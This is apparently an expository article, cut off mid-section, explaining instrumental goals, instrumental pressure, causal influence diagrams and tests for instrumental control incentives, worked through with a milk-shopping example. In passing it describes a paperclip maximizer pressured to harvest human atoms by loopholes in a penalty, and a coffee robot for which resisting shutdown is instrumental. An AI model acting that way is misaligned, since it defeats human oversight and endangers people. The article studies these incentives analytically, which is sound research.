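# Instrumental events and instrumental pressure in value alignment theory

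## What "instrumental" means for an agent that chooses by consequences

Value alignment theory studies how to build artificial intelligence so that running it is a good idea. To describe what an AI system would do on the way to its goal, the theory distinguishes between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it because it leads to something else. An event that an agent wants for the second reason is *instrumental* for that agent. The agent is then under *instrumental pressure* to bring the event about, even if it never acts on that pressure.

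In the stock example, a person at home wants to drink milk and has none. To get some, the person has to drive to the store, which requires being inside the car, which in turn requires opening the car door. Arbital's *Instrumental*, the short wiki page that supplies the example, defines an instrumental goal as an event E that an agent tries to bring about for the sake of some other goal G, and it uses "instrumental strategy" and "subgoal" as synonyms. Opening the door and being inside the car both fit this definition. The same event can be both an E and a G, since being inside the car is the goal for which the person opens the door and also a step toward getting to the store. The definition uses "event" loosely, to cover both actions, such as opening a door, and the states that result, such as being inside the car.

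Arbital was intended as a successor to Wikipedia and had many pages on mathematics and AI alignment. The project ended in 2017, and LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, took over its public pages in February 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote the material around 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*. The page on "Instrumental" is unsigned and undated. The companion page on instrumental pressure is credited to "Eliezer Yudkowsky, et al." and dates from December 2015. LessWrong's index of the imported pages also uses the phrase "instrumental events", which is the most convenient name because "goal" and "strategy" both have other uses.

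### What the agent must be able to do

Calling an event instrumental presupposes a *consequentialist agent*, one that selects an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This sense of "consequentialist" is separate from the ethical theory of consequentialism, which concerns what makes actions right. A consequentialist agent can have any goal, including a pointless one.

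The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone predicts that this machine would improve its own cognitive abilities if it had the means. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* lists four assumptions behind the prediction:

1. The maximizer can forecast the consequences of improving itself and of not trying to.
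2. It forecasts more paperclips eventually if it improves itself, and fewer if it does not try.
3. It ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them.
4. It outputs the immediate action that it predicts will lead to more paperclips.

The second assumption is about the agent's beliefs in one particular case, so it can fail even in an agent with the general abilities to forecast, rank outcomes and act on the ranking. A paperclip maximizer that expected any attempt at self-improvement to wreck it would forecast fewer paperclips from trying it, so self-improvement would not be instrumental for it. The fourth assumption, that the agent acts on its ranking, is easy to overlook. A system might forecast accurately and rank outcomes consistently but choose its actions some other way, such as by copying what a human would do. Anyone who claims that an event is instrumental for a system, and infers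 that the system will pursue it, needs all four assumptions.

Ranking outcomes is enough to choose an action only when the agent is certain what each action will lead to. Someone may prefer milk to no milk, and no milk to a car accident, but that ranking does not settle whether to drive when there is a small chance of an accident, because the choice also depends on how much worse the accident is. Arbital therefore adds that a coherent agent facing uncertain consequences needs a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, its *utility*. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

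How far the forecasts reach also matters. A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a consequentialist about the board: it picks a move for the sake of the positions that the move and the replies to it lead to. An event off the board, such as a loud noise that distracts the opponent, cannot be instrumental for such a program however much it would help, because the program forecasts nothing off the board. Human planners cross from one domain to another. Arbital's example ends, again, with milk: a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the tournament pays prize money, and the money rents a car that can drive to the supermarket. An AI that could follow chains of that kind would have a far larger stock of possible instrumental events than the chess program has. (Some systems, natural selection among them, behave as if they chose by consequences although they make no forecasts,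 and the vocabulary fits these "pseudoconsequentialist" systems less neatly.)

An agent can find its instrumental events by *backward chaining*. It starts from the outcome it wants and works out which events would probably bring that outcome about. It then does the same for one of those events, and keeps going until it reaches something it can do now. The milk drinker reasons back from the milk to the store, then to the car, then to the door. The milk drinker can open the door immediately, so the search stops there, and the steps are carried out in reverse order.

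The chess program, which works forward from the available moves to their results, shows that there are other methods. An agent that always worked forward could compare whole plans by their outcomes and never hold "be inside the car" as a separate item. It is unclear whether being inside the car would be instrumental for that agent. The first definition refers to what an agent tries to bring about, which may suggest an item on some internal list. Arbital's later page *Instrumental convergence* is more permissive. Under its definition, a policy is an agent's instrumental strategy for a later state if the agent selects the policy because it expects the policy to achieve that state, and the strategy can be implicit in the actions chosen. The permissive reading seems better, because two people who drive to the store for milk have the same reason to be in their cars whether they planned forward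 or backward.

### Terminal and instrumental goals

A chain of reasons must end at a *terminal goal*, which the agent wants regardless of what it leads to. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* distinguishes terminal from instrumental preferences by where they come from. Someone who enjoys eating chocolate does not derive that preference from anything the eating will cause later, so the preference is local to that event. The wish to get into a car, by contrast, derives from the future that the person expects to follow.

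An instrumental goal depends on an expected future, so it disappears when the expectation does. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) has a version of the shopping trip in which the traveller wants chocolate and has already pocketed the car keys when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the local supermarket. There is now no reason to drive there, get into the car or carry the keys, so the traveller takes the keys back out. The traveller still wants chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

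The same essay contains an objection to the simple definition. Suppose a person regards saving a sister's life as terminal, but saving her would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. The person would not save her, so the wish to save her seems to depend on its consequences, which would make it instrumental. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly the wrong result, and the idea of a local preference helps explain why. The sister's survival is worth as much to the person as before, but the loss of the Earth has its own, very negative value, which changes the person's judgment of the action that would cause both.

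Summing instrumental values over a web of events also has no clear meaning, according to Arbital, because the sum counts the same value more than once. Suppose drinking the milk is worth 1 to the person. If the open door, being in the car and being at the store are each given a value of 1 because they lead to the milk, the total is 4, although the person gains only one drink of milk.

An agent can have an instrumental goal without a separate drive for it. Airplane passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere and expect the tickets to get them there. They don't need to enjoy buying tickets, and they wouldn't necessarily buy another if offered one. Separate drives do exist in some cases, such as human curiosity, which persists even when the knowledge is of no use. Arbital attributes this to natural selection, which gave humans curiosity as an independent drive. A single event can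 therefore be both terminal and instrumental, as when someone who loves driving also needs to get somewhere by car.

### Why the alignment authors avoid "instrumental value"

Philosophers would say that the open car door has instrumental value. The page on "Instrumental" mentions this phrase but doesn't adopt it, because alignment theorists already used "value" to mean the speaker's ultimate goal. LessWrong's entry on the word describes this goal as what the speaker wants or should want to see in the final outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth. Candidates include human flourishing and fun. Because people disagree about the candidates, the word serves as a placeholder that lets them discuss shared technical problems without first settling that disagreement. The entry explicitly says that "value" does not mean the goals that the builders give the AI.

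When "value" is reserved for what is good for humanity, the sentence "controlling more matter has instrumental value for the paperclip maximizer" is misleading. The writer means that controlling more matter would let the maximizer make more paperclips, but a reader who knows the convention may think this would lead to something good for humanity.

Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* distinguishes five things that people may mean by an AI's "values": what the programmers said they wanted, what they meant, what they should want, which preferences the AI explicitly represents, and what its behaviour tends to bring about. It reserves "value" for what the programmers should want. "Utility" refers to what the agent prefers, without implying approval, so for a paperclip maximizer an outcome has higher utility exactly when it contains more paperclips. "Goal" and "want" can be used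 for anything, terminal or instrumental, which is why "instrumental goal" is acceptable but "instrumental value" is not.

The literature does not follow this usage everywhere. The Arbital page on terminal and instrumental goals uses "instrumental values" without comment, and LessWrong's *Instrumental Value*, last edited in 2017, has the phrase as its title. In most such places, readers can take it to mean "instrumental goal" without losing any meaning.

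The contrast between terminal and instrumental goals is close to the philosophers' contrast between ends and means, which is easy to confuse with the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goods. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separated final goods, which people value as ends, from intrinsic goods, whose goodness does not come from any other source. One of her examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. The pan may be good for its own sake because of the role it plays in people's lives, in which case it has final value but not intrinsic value.

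### Instrumental pressure

Taken strictly, the definition of an instrumental goal covers only what an agent tries to bring about. But an agent can have a reason to bring about an event and still do something else because other reasons weigh more. The term "instrumental pressure" covers that case. In LessWrong's *Instrumental pressure* (2015), an agent is under instrumental pressure to bring about E if it is a consequentialist with some goal G and will want to bring about E to achieve G, "ceteris paribus and absent defeaters". "Ceteris paribus" means "other things being equal". The page does not define "defeater", but the term most naturally means any consideration that keeps a reason from prevailing.

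Those qualifications are the most important part of the definition. If the roads are icy, the person without milk may decide that the trip is not worth the risk. Being in the car would still lead to milk, so there is still pressure toward being in the car, but the danger outweighs it. If instead the roads are clear but the store has run out of milk, driving there would gain nothing, so there is no such pressure. An observer would see the car stay in the driveway in both cases. A change in circumstances can reveal the difference, since winter tyres might lead the person to drive in the first case but would make no difference in the second.

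The case that concerns alignment theorists has the same structure as the icy road example. A paperclip maximizer that is penalized for killing humans may well kill none. But it would still gain paperclips by using the atoms in human bodies, and there may be some way to get those atoms that the penalty does not cover.

Instrumental pressure is the gain in expected utility that an event offers by helping to achieve the agent's goal, other things equal. The page speaks of a system "experiencing" pressure, but the definition involves no feeling or force. A claim about pressure can be true even if the agent never brings about the event, so it is weaker than a prediction of behaviour and harder to refute by observation. Checking it requires knowing the agent's goal and its beliefs about what causes what.

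The page on "Instrumental" leaves that part undone. Its last line of text is a task for a later writer to explain, using a Bayes net (a diagram of events with probabilities on the links between them), why some ways of writing expected utility make the idea clearer than others. Deciding an actual case requires much the same material. The first step is to model the agent's goals and its beliefs about causes. One can then test whether the event is instrumental, state the conditions under which it serves the goal, and measure the pressure toward it. Conclusions about many agents at once, or about an AI system that someone has built, depend on all these steps, so they must come last.

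## Writing down the agent's goals and its beliefs about causes

A neighbour who watches someone drive to the store cannot tell why the driver wants to be there, because the same drive fits several explanations. Being at the store is instrumental if the driver wants milk and believes that the store sells it, but terminal if the driver simply likes the store. It is also instrumental if the driver wants to post a letter and wrongly believes that the store has a postbox, even though going there will not get the letter posted.

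To tell these cases apart, the neighbour needs both a utility function for the driver and a causal model, which records the driver's beliefs about what leads to what. Ordinary language does not separate the two. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky notes that English uses the same verb for wanting to save a sister's life, a terminal goal, and wanting to give her penicillin, an instrumental one.

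Knowing only the goal is not enough either. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot who wants to reach a safe altitude, which differs for aeroplanes and helicopters. The paper cites Miller and colleagues (2019) for the stronger claim that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. A later post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues is more cautious and lists extending that result to other types of incentive as future work.

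### A decision system with four parts

Yudkowsky separates the two descriptions with a very simple decision system. A person's sister has flesh-eating pneumonia, and the person must decide whether to give her penicillin. The system has four parts:

- The outcomes are that the sister lives and that she dies.
- The actions are to give penicillin and not to give it.
- The utility function assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying.
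- The conditional probability function states how likely each outcome is after each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3.

In symbols, the expected utility of an action A, summed over the outcomes O, is:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and withholding it has 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher expected utility, so it gives the penicillin.

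Preferences about the sister appear only in the utility function, and beliefs about penicillin appear only in the conditional probability function, so either function can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the person comes to believe that the sister would live with probability only 0.1 if given penicillin. The expected utility of giving it falls to 0.1, and the system withholds it, even though the person cares about her as much as before.

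### Where the instrumental events go

This system contains no instrumental events, because it links actions directly to outcomes. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone throwing a rock at an apple tree. The rock flies through the air, hits an apple and knocks it off the branch, but the system records only the throw, the apple on the ground and the probability that connects them.

The system can still handle plans with many steps if each "action" stands for a whole sequence of acts. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten possible acts at each of six steps, there are a million sequences. The system also cannot reject a group of plans together. A human planner would immediately discard every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot, but this system would have to score each of them separately.

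A more serious problem for identifying instrumental events is that the numbers 0.9 and 0.3 fit more than one account of what happens between the agent's choice and the outcome. Perhaps the penicillin kills the bacteria and the sister recovers. Or perhaps the penicillin does nothing, but the nurse who comes to inject it also starts an oxygen supply, and the oxygen saves her. The expected utilities and the choice are the same in both cases, but getting penicillin into her blood is a step toward her survival only in the first.

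The remedy is to draw the events between the agent's actions and its goal as a network. Suppose event B tends to lead to C, however the agent brings B about. B is then instrumental for an agent that wants C, and the agent can find B by backward chaining from C. Yudkowsky regards this as a shortcut for computing plans, one to drop where it stops working.

### Networks that represent causes

The arrows in such a network have to represent causes, not just correlations. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.3. The grass becomes green for certain if it is on, and with probability 0.3 if it is off. Someone who sees green grass should raise the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.3 to about 0.59 (0.3 divided by 0.51, the overall probability of green grass). But someone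 who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.3.

Painting the grass is an *intervention*, which sets one event from outside and leaves the rest of the causal model unchanged. An agent choosing an action needs to know what its intervention would do. It cannot learn this from the joint probabilities of sprinkler and grass, because they are the same whether the sprinkler affects the grass or the grass affects the sprinkler.

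Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* that this matters for instrumental events in particular. They compare two diagrams of a situation in which a variable X affects the agent's utility. Both diagrams give the same joint probabilities whatever policy the agent follows, but only one has an arrow from X to the utility. Only that diagram correctly implies that the agent has a reason to control X.

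### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal network that also contains the agent's choice and its goal. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) credits its kinds of node to Howard and Matheson (1984) and the causal reading of its arrows to Judea Pearl (2009). Each node is one of the following:

- A *decision node*, drawn as a rectangle, is a choice the agent makes.
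- A *chance node*, drawn as a circle, is anything else that may happen, including events that follow with certainty from others.
- A *utility node*, drawn as a diamond, is something the agent scores. No arrows leave it.

An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop. The agent picks a policy, a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns a choice. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum over all the utility nodes.

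In Hammond and colleagues' example, Mr Jones wants green grass. Rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is his decision node, and the greenness of the grass is his utility node. An arrow from rain to the sprinkler means he sees whether it is raining before he decides. One of his best policies is to turn the sprinkler on when it is dry and leave it off when it rains.

The diagram separates goals from beliefs, as the four-part system did. The diamonds represent the utility function, and the rest of the network, with its probabilities, is the causal model. If no path of arrows leads from one variable to another, the second cannot causally depend on the first. A path shows only that it can, as *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, and the probabilities determine whether it does.

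Some questions require a more detailed version, the *structural causal influence model*. It moves all chance into background variables, such as whether the road is blocked this morning, so that every other node except the decision is fully determined by its causes. One can then hold the background variables fixed and ask what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

### The shopping model

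In the milk example, the shopper has no milk and can drive to the store, order a delivery or stay home.

| Node | Kind | What it depends on | Probability or value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Decision | Nothing | Drive, order a delivery or stay home |
| Fuel burned | Chance | Choice | Certain if the shopper drives, otherwise impossible |
| At the store | Chance | Choice | 0.95 if the shopper drives, otherwise 0 |
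| Store has milk | Chance | Nothing in the model | 0.9 |
| Purchase | Chance | At the store, store has milk | Certain if both hold, otherwise impossible |
| Receipt | Chance | Purchase | Certain after a purchase, otherwise impossible |
| Delivery arrives | Chance | Choice | 0.6 if the shopper orders, otherwise 0 |
| Milk | Chance | Purchase, delivery arrives | Certain after either, otherwise impossible |
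| Utility | Utility | Milk | 1 with milk, 0 without |

Driving brings milk only if the shopper reaches the store and the store has milk. The model treats these as independent, so the probabilities multiply:

- EU(drive) = 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.855
- EU(order a delivery) = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- EU(stay home) = 0

The shopper chooses to drive. Yudkowsky's four-part system would make the same choice from the three numbers alone, but it would not represent the store, the purchase or the receipt.

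No arrows leave "fuel burned", because the shopper is indifferent to it and nothing else in the model depends on it. The node stands for the emptier tank after the trip. Combustion does help to move the car, and a more detailed model could include it as a separate event on the way to the store. No arrows leave "receipt" either. The purchase causes both the receipt and the milk, so a shopper who drives comes home with both or neither, but in this model the receipt does not help produce the milk.

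### How a change of belief changes what is instrumental

If the shopper hears that the store has sold out of milk, the probability that it has milk falls from 0.9 to 0, and the expected utility of driving there falls from 0.855 to 0. Being at the store is no longer instrumental, although milk still has a utility of 1.

A smaller change can alter the shopper's choice without altering which events are instrumental. If the probability that the store has milk falls to 0.6, driving is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, slightly less than the 0.6 for delivery, so the shopper orders delivery instead. Being at the store would still be a way to get milk, but delivery is now the better one. The choice switches when the probability falls below about 0.63 (0.6 / 0.95).

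An event can also become instrumental without changing the agent's choice. In the model, a shopper who has paid gets the milk home with or without the receipt. Now suppose the shopper believes that a guard at the exit turns back anyone who can't show one. The probability of getting the milk home without a receipt changes from 1 to 0, and the diagram gains an arrow from the receipt to the milk. The receipt is now instrumental. But every purchase still comes with a receipt, so driving is still worth 0.855, the shopper still drives, and an observer outside the store would notice no difference.

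The shopper may also be unsure whether there is a guard. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that does not know the true causal model. It assigns probabilities to the possible models and revises them as it intervenes and observes the results. If the shopper thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a guard checks receipts, losing the receipt would lower the chance of getting paid-for milk home from 100 percent to 80 percent. That gives the shopper some reason to keep the receipt, so an event can be instrumental for an agent even if the agent thinks the event probably makes no difference.

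All of these probabilities are the shopper's own beliefs, and they may be false. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a well-known case in which a man called Louis wants to kill his uncle. On the way to the uncle's house, he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Hitting the pedestrian leads to the uncle's death in an accurate causal model, but not in Louis's model, because he doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle. He therefore did not hit the pedestrian in order to kill his uncle.

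Ward and colleagues allow a diagram to represent either the agent's beliefs, which is the usual reading when the subject is what the agent intends, or the world, which is more useful for inferring intentions from observed behaviour. An analyst needs to say which the diagram represents. A similar distinction applies to learning systems. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, uses diagrams for the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimizes, which may differ from the structure that produces its data.

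Keeping beliefs separate from goals also helps with disagreements between people. In Yudkowsky's example, two people debate banning guns. One expects a ban to reduce crime and the other expects it to increase crime. Both want less crime, so they differ over the causal model. If each thinks the other wants a different outcome, they will misunderstand what evidence could settle the dispute.

### Mistakes in the utility function

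One mistake is to put instrumental events into the utility function. An agent built only to maximize its genetic fitness would not need a separate terminal goal of eating, because it could work out that starving is bad for fitness. Yudkowsky describes people who think the agent would starve without that goal. Adding the extra goal can also do harm. Suppose someone adds a value of 1 for being at the store to the shopping model, because being there leads to milk. When the store has sold out, driving is still worth 0.95 and delivery only 0.6, so this shopper drives to a store known to have no milk.

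Describing terminal goals as unconditional creates another difficulty. Arbital mentions the philosophers' definition of terminal value as value that is "unconditional on future events", which is open to the objection about the sister and the black hole. The four-part system avoids this problem because it gives one score to the whole outcome, "the sister recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth". A causal influence diagram can instead have one utility node for the sister and another for the Earth. If her survival is worth 1 and the loss of the Earth −1,000,000, the outcome totals −999,999. The goal is unconditional in the sense that her survival still contributes its full 1.

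A goal can also be too narrow. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader, J Thomas, observed that if the goal is for the sister not to die of the infection, it is met if a black hole kills her first. The utility function has to score what the person cares about, which is presumably the sister's survival.

Another commenter doubted that terminal goals exist. A chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the positions where it stops, so perhaps "terminal" only marks where an agent stops calculating. A reply pointed out that the program's terminal outcomes are wins, losses and draws. The score where the search stops is an estimate of how likely that position is to lead to a win. More computing time would let the program search further and change the estimate, but a win would still be worth the same.

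### Scoring an action as if it were an outcome

The chess score is easy to mistake for a utility because it is a number attached to a position, just as a utility is a number attached to an outcome. Yudkowsky finds the same confusion in an argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother helps her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, which does not make her happy. The philosopher answers that she still valued that choice above the others because she felt it was important.

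The answer switches from the utility of outcomes to the expected utility of an action. Any agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action it rates highest, whether its goal is a son's life, its own pleasure or paperclips. So the fact that the mother rated the push highest is no evidence that she is selfish. Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity. Yudkowsky compares the switch to a type error in programming, where a program tries to use one kind of data as if it were another.

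Not every decision theory makes this distinction. *Risk*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's course on decision theory, uses an axiom of Richard Jeffrey's under which actions have utilities too, and derives that an action's utility equals its expected utility. Yudkowsky's strict separation is therefore a choice of formalism, but his objection to the philosopher holds without it. In Jeffrey's theory, the utility of the push still comes from the utilities of the outcomes it may have, so we can't tell from a high score for the push which outcomes the mother cares about.

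The philosopher could make a better argument by including the choice in the outcome. Schwarz's chapter defends this move with an example about a different mother, who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. If the outcomes are only "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities can explain her preference, because the expected utility of the toss lies between the utilities of those two outcomes. But she cares about fairness, so "Abbie gets it after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie gets it because her mother picked her", and it can have a higher utility.

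Similarly, a mother might care about having chosen to save her son. But if she cared only about that, she would be indifferent between a push that saves him and one that fails, since she makes the same choice in both cases. That is a substantive claim about her preferences, and it is probably false of most mothers.

### Networks that leave events out

The shopping model has no node for opening the car door, so a test run on the diagram can't show whether opening it is instrumental. Adding that node between the choice to drive and arrival at the store wouldn't change any expected utility, as long as the probability of arriving stays at 0.95.

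The omission is harmless here because everyone knows about car doors. It could matter more in Ward and colleagues' example of a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. Their diagram includes getting the beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting attempts to switch the robot off before the coffee arrives. A designer who drew only the beans, the machine and the coffee would show accurately how coffee is made, but could not discover from the diagram that resisting shutdown also helps. Resisting shutdown would still be instrumental for the robot if the robot's own model included the off switch.

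Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the causal relationships to be known, and add that many of these follow directly from how the designers build the agent and its objective. That helps with the parts of the network the designers control, but less with whatever else the agent may come across in the world.

Even a network with enough nodes can be wrong if the machine detects something other than what a person means by a node. A commenter on Hammond and colleagues' introduction imagined a sprinkler with a sensor that turns it on when there is a violet cube on the lawn. The owner puts out a cube and comes back a week later to dead grass. The cube was covered in a fine mixture of red and blue paint, which looked violet to the owner but did not register as violet on the sensor. In the owner's network, "violet cube on the lawn" was true and led to water, but the sensor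 was responding to a different variable that the owner had not included.

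## Testing whether an event is instrumental

Once the shopper's goal and beliefs are in a diagram, an analyst can apply two formal tests to each event in it. The *instrumental control incentive* detects whether the shopper's choice can change their utility through the event. The *guarantee test* detects whether the event was part of the reason for the shopper's actual choice. Under both tests, being at the store is instrumental and the receipt is not. The results differ for events that the shopper has some reason to bring about but does not pursue, such as a delivery arriving on a day when the shopper drives.

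### Changing one event and leaving the rest alone

Suppose the shopper drives, and every consequence of driving stays the same except that the shopper's location is what it would have been after staying home. The tank is emptier, but the shopper is not at the store and so buys no milk. Expected utility falls from 0.855 to 0. The choice to drive therefore affects utility through the shopper's being at the store, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on that event.

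In symbols, let X be the event under test and d an alternative decision. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X had that value while everything else followed from the agent's real choice. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy:

E[U_{X_d} | pa_D] ≠ E[U | pa_D]

Here pa_D stands for what the agent observes before deciding. Carey and colleagues, whose earlier paper uses the shorter name "control incentive", specify that the two sides must differ for at least one alternative decision and at least one observation with nonzero probability. The shopper observes nothing and has a single best choice, so the test only has to cover the two alternatives, staying home and ordering a delivery.

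In a later post, Everitt and colleagues describe the same comparison by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy would change the agent's utility, there is an incentive on X.

Buying milk is instrumental, as being at the store is, because a shopper who drives there but buys nothing has no milk. Burning fuel and getting a receipt are not instrumental, because a shopper who reached the store without burning any fuel, or came home without a receipt, would still have a 0.855 chance of having milk.

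The shopper is under instrumental pressure toward the delivery, even though driving is the better plan and the shopper orders nothing. If the shopper drove and a delivery also came as often as it does after an order, the shopper would end up without milk only if both failed. The chance of that is 0.145 × 0.4 = 0.058, so the expected utility would be 0.942. This differs from the 0.855 for driving alone, so there is an incentive on the delivery's arrival.

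The definition of an instrumental control incentive also counts milk, although milk is what the shopper wants in the end, because the choice affects utility through milk. To separate means from ends, the analyst still has to look at what the utility function scores. The definition also uses "not equal" rather than "less than", so it includes incentives to avoid an event. For example, if burning fuel lowers the shopper's utility by 0.05, driving is worth 0.805, and driving without burning fuel would be worth 0.855. These values differ, so there is an incentive on fuel, but it is an incentive to save fuel. An analyst who finds an instrumental control incentive should therefore check its direction before calling the event instrumental.

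### Reading the answer off the arrows

An analyst can get part of the answer from the diagram without knowing any probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the shopping model, one such path goes from the choice to being at the store, then to the purchase, the milk and the utility. Fuel and the receipt are not on such a path because no arrows leave them. "Store has milk" is not on one either, because no arrow leads into it.

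The criterion is *sound and complete*. Soundness means that if there is no path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. This holds because, without a path, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility, so replacing X by X_d leaves the utility unchanged.

Completeness means that if there is a path, at least one set of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces an incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing an example in which every variable is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all others stay at 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. Giving X the value it would have had after a decision of 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

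A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. When the store has sold out of milk, the diagram has the same arrows as before, but the shopper's best choice is now to order a delivery, which is worth 0.6. Being at the store as well would not raise that value, so the shopper has no incentive to be there, even though the diagram has a path through the store. Completeness guarantees that no rule using only the arrows could rule out more cases.

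The arrows also do not indicate size. They look the same whether the store has milk on 90 percent of days or 1 percent, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strengths of different incentives.

### What the agent would influence if it could

The shopper would like the store to have milk, but none of the shopper's choices affects the stock. Such an event has *value of control*, meaning that the agent could attain a higher expected utility if it could also decide how the event turned out. If the store were certain to have milk, driving would have an expected utility of 0.95 instead of 0.855.

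Carey and colleagues introduced the narrower concept because an earlier definition of incentives, based on value of control, was too broad. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Their own example is a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Attendance affects the results, and the lecturer can change attendance by putting the lecture online. Illness also affects attendance, so the lecturer would gain from controlling it, but the decision doesn't influence who falls ill.

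The table gives both results for the shopping model, where the best choice is to drive and is worth 0.855.

| Event | Utility of driving if the event went as after another choice | Control incentive? | Best utility with free control of the event | Value of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the store | 0 (as after staying home) | Yes | 0.96 | Yes |
| Purchase | 0 (as after staying home) | Yes | 1 | Yes |
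| Milk | 0 (as after staying home) | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Delivery arrives | 0.942 (as after ordering) | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Store has milk | 0.855 | No | 0.95 | Yes |
| Fuel burned | 0.855 | No | 0.855 | No |
| Receipt | 0.855 | No | 0.855 | No |

The top row is 0.96 because a shopper who could be at the store without driving there would use the choice to order a delivery as well. The shopper would then get no milk only if the store had none and the delivery did not arrive, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

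Value of control matters when an agent may gain new options. If the shopper learns that the store will put a carton aside for anyone who phones, the analyst must add an arrow from the choice to the stock, and the stock then has an instrumental control incentive. The shopper's goal has not changed, and an analyst who had already listed the events with value of control would have known that the shopper might want to influence the stock.

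### The guarantee test

An instrumental control incentive on the delivery does not explain why the shopper drove. Ward and colleagues define the outcomes an agent intends to cause as its reasons for choosing its action. They give three informal definitions, each refining the last, and then a formal one. They use the agent's own causal model, including any false beliefs.

By the simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want the fire as much as before, so he did not intend to destroy the car,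 even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

In the shopping model, the test compares driving with staying home. Suppose that whenever driving would have led to a purchase, the purchase happened without the shopper leaving home. Staying home would then be worth 0.855, the same as driving, so the shopper who drives intends the purchase. Being at the store and having milk also pass the test. Burning the fuel and producing the receipt fail it, because staying home would still be worth 0 if it did either.

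The test applies to particular outcomes rather than to variables, as the control incentive does. For example, a robot surgeon operates on a patient with a brain tumour who has a low chance of surviving the operation but is certain to die without it. The patient dies. There is an instrumental control incentive on whether the patient lives, but that variable covers both survival and death, which the guarantee test treats differently. If the patient were sure to survive without surgery, withholding surgery would be just as good, so the robot aims at survival. Guaranteeing that the patient dies without surgery would not make withholding it any better, so the robot does not intend the death that its operation helps to cause.

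#### Several reasons for one act

The simplest definition can fail when an agent acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. If she received only one of these benefits, she would rather keep the money. Her donation also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she does not care about.

Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the money is worth 5. Donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Keeping her money and still getting one benefit would be worth only 4, so no single benefit passes the test. Keeping her money and getting two would be worth 8, which is more than 7, so any two benefits pass together. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set that passes as a whole. To exclude the newsletter, they also require that no smaller part of the set passes. Helping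 people and looking good form such a set. Adding the newsletter gives a larger set that also passes, but that set is not minimal, because the two benefits pass without it. Each of the three benefits belongs to some minimal pair, so she intends all three.

The simplest definition works for some donors who have several reasons to donate. If the money were worth 10 to Alice, donating would be worth 2, and keeping the money with one benefit guaranteed would be worth 4. Each benefit would then pass the test by itself. The more refined definition covers both cases, so there is no need to work out in advance which applies.

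#### Outcomes that depend on chance

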